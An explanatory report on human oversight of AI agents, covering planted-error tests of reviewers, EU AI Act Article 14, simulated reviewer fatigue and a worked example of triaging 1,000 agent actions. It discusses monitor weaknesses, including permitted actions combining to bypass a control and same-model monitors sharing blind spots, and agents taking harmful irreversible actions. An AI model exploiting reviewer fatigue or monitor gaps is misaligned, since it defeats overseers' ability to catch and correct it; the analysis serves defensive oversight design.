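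*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests planting errors taken from an agent's real history. Reviewers with plenty of time first establish the right answer in each case, and the company then compares their answers with what busy overseers catch. The paper also proposes limiting each reviewer's workload and reserving some decisions for people, to keep them engaged and in practice. These proposals are sensible, but the paper gives no trial results for them.

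### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on the system, interpret its output, and intervene in, override, reverse or disregard what it does.

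An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

A developer can satisfy part of Article 14 by building suitable controls, such as a stop button. Staying alert to over-reliance is harder because it depends on the person. Manzey's students and the Python programmers all had instructions that should have made them wary, but many still accepted faulty work. Neither experiment tested Article 14, but together they suggest that a warning will not be enough to prevent over-reliance.

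A direct test of human oversight would plant errors in a high-risk system at a realistic rate and count how many its trained overseers corrected and how many good decisions they overturned. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum detection rate, so a company might be able to show that its overseers can override the system without showing that they do so when it is wrong.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that emergency switches and rollbacks may be useless once an agent has done something irreversible. It also notes that close oversight can cancel much of the benefit of an agent that works alone.

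### Attention as a budget

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a way to choose which of an agent's actions to send to a reviewer who can't examine them all. An automated guard gave a risk score to each of 125 coding-agent actions, such as installing a package or deleting files, and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer.

In one version, the simulated reviewer was perfect for the first 25 reviews. After that, its reliability fell by 2 percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. When the guard sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones did. Turan also tried reviewers who tired after fewer or more reviews, and in each case the best policy was to send only some of the actions.

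No people took part, and Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue. It also depends on the order of the queue, because in this model reviewing harmless actions uses up attention before a dangerous one arrives. A longer list would do no harm if the reviewer could check the riskiest actions first, but an agent that needs permission in the middle of a task usually can't wait until the end of the day.

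The 125 actions were also unusual, because Turan chose many hard cases and two-thirds of the actions counted as dangerous. Dangerous actions are presumably much rarer in ordinary use, so it is more important there to keep harmless ones away from the reviewer.

### One reviewer and 1,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and its reviewer has time to examine 20 properly. Ten of the actions are harmful. Eight can't be reversed, in line with Anthropic's estimate of 0.8%, and one of those eight is also harmful. The agent waits for approval whenever the reviewer checks an action. A proper examination catches 80% of harmful actions. If the reviewer has to approve all 1,000 actions, she catches 5% of the harmful ones, the share of Anthropic's testers who rejected a dangerous command after 50 or more prompts.

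| What the reviewer checks | Harmful actions stopped each day, out of 10 | Chance of stopping the irreversible one |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, quickly | 0.5 | 5% |
| 20 at random | 0.16 | 1.6% |
| Only the 8 irreversible actions | 0.8 | 80% |
| The 8 irreversible actions and 12 others at random | 0.89 | 80% |

Checking only the irreversible actions is by far the best way to prevent lasting harm, and it takes less than half of the reviewer's time. Random checks prevent almost no lasting harm, but they help estimate how often the agent goes wrong, because the reviewer would carefully examine 1,000 ordinary actions over 50 days.

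The advantage depends on recognising irreversible actions automatically. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the number of false alarms determines whether a human review queue remains usable. In this example, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of the reversible actions adds about ten cases a day, and the reviewer can still handle them all. At 5% it adds about 50, so she has time for only about a third of the queue, and her chance of stopping the harmful irreversible action falls to about 28%. An agent whose job is to send emails or make payments would overload her even with a perfect filter, because so many of its actions are irreversible.

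In most cases, at least nine harmful actions a day still go ahead, and they can be reversed only if somebody notices them. Some harm also comes from combinations of actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes several permitted actions that together bypass a control, which checking each action separately would not reveal. Automated monitoring of the whole sequence might catch this, though a monitor built on the same model as the agent could share its blind spots.

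Twenty examinations a day may also be far too few for high reliability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The reviewer in the example can examine 2%. A company choosing between two agents should therefore measure how much review each one needs, since agents with similar accuracy may require very different amounts of labour.

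The assumed 80% catch rate is the least certain figure. The reviewer has good reason to look closely when one action in eight is harmful. But if the agent improved until a harmful irreversible action came only once a year, she would approve about 2,900 harmless ones for each harmful one, and would again face the problem of rare signals. To test whether she still catches 80%, she could use four of her 12 spare examinations each day for planted errors, which would provide 100 tests in five working weeks.
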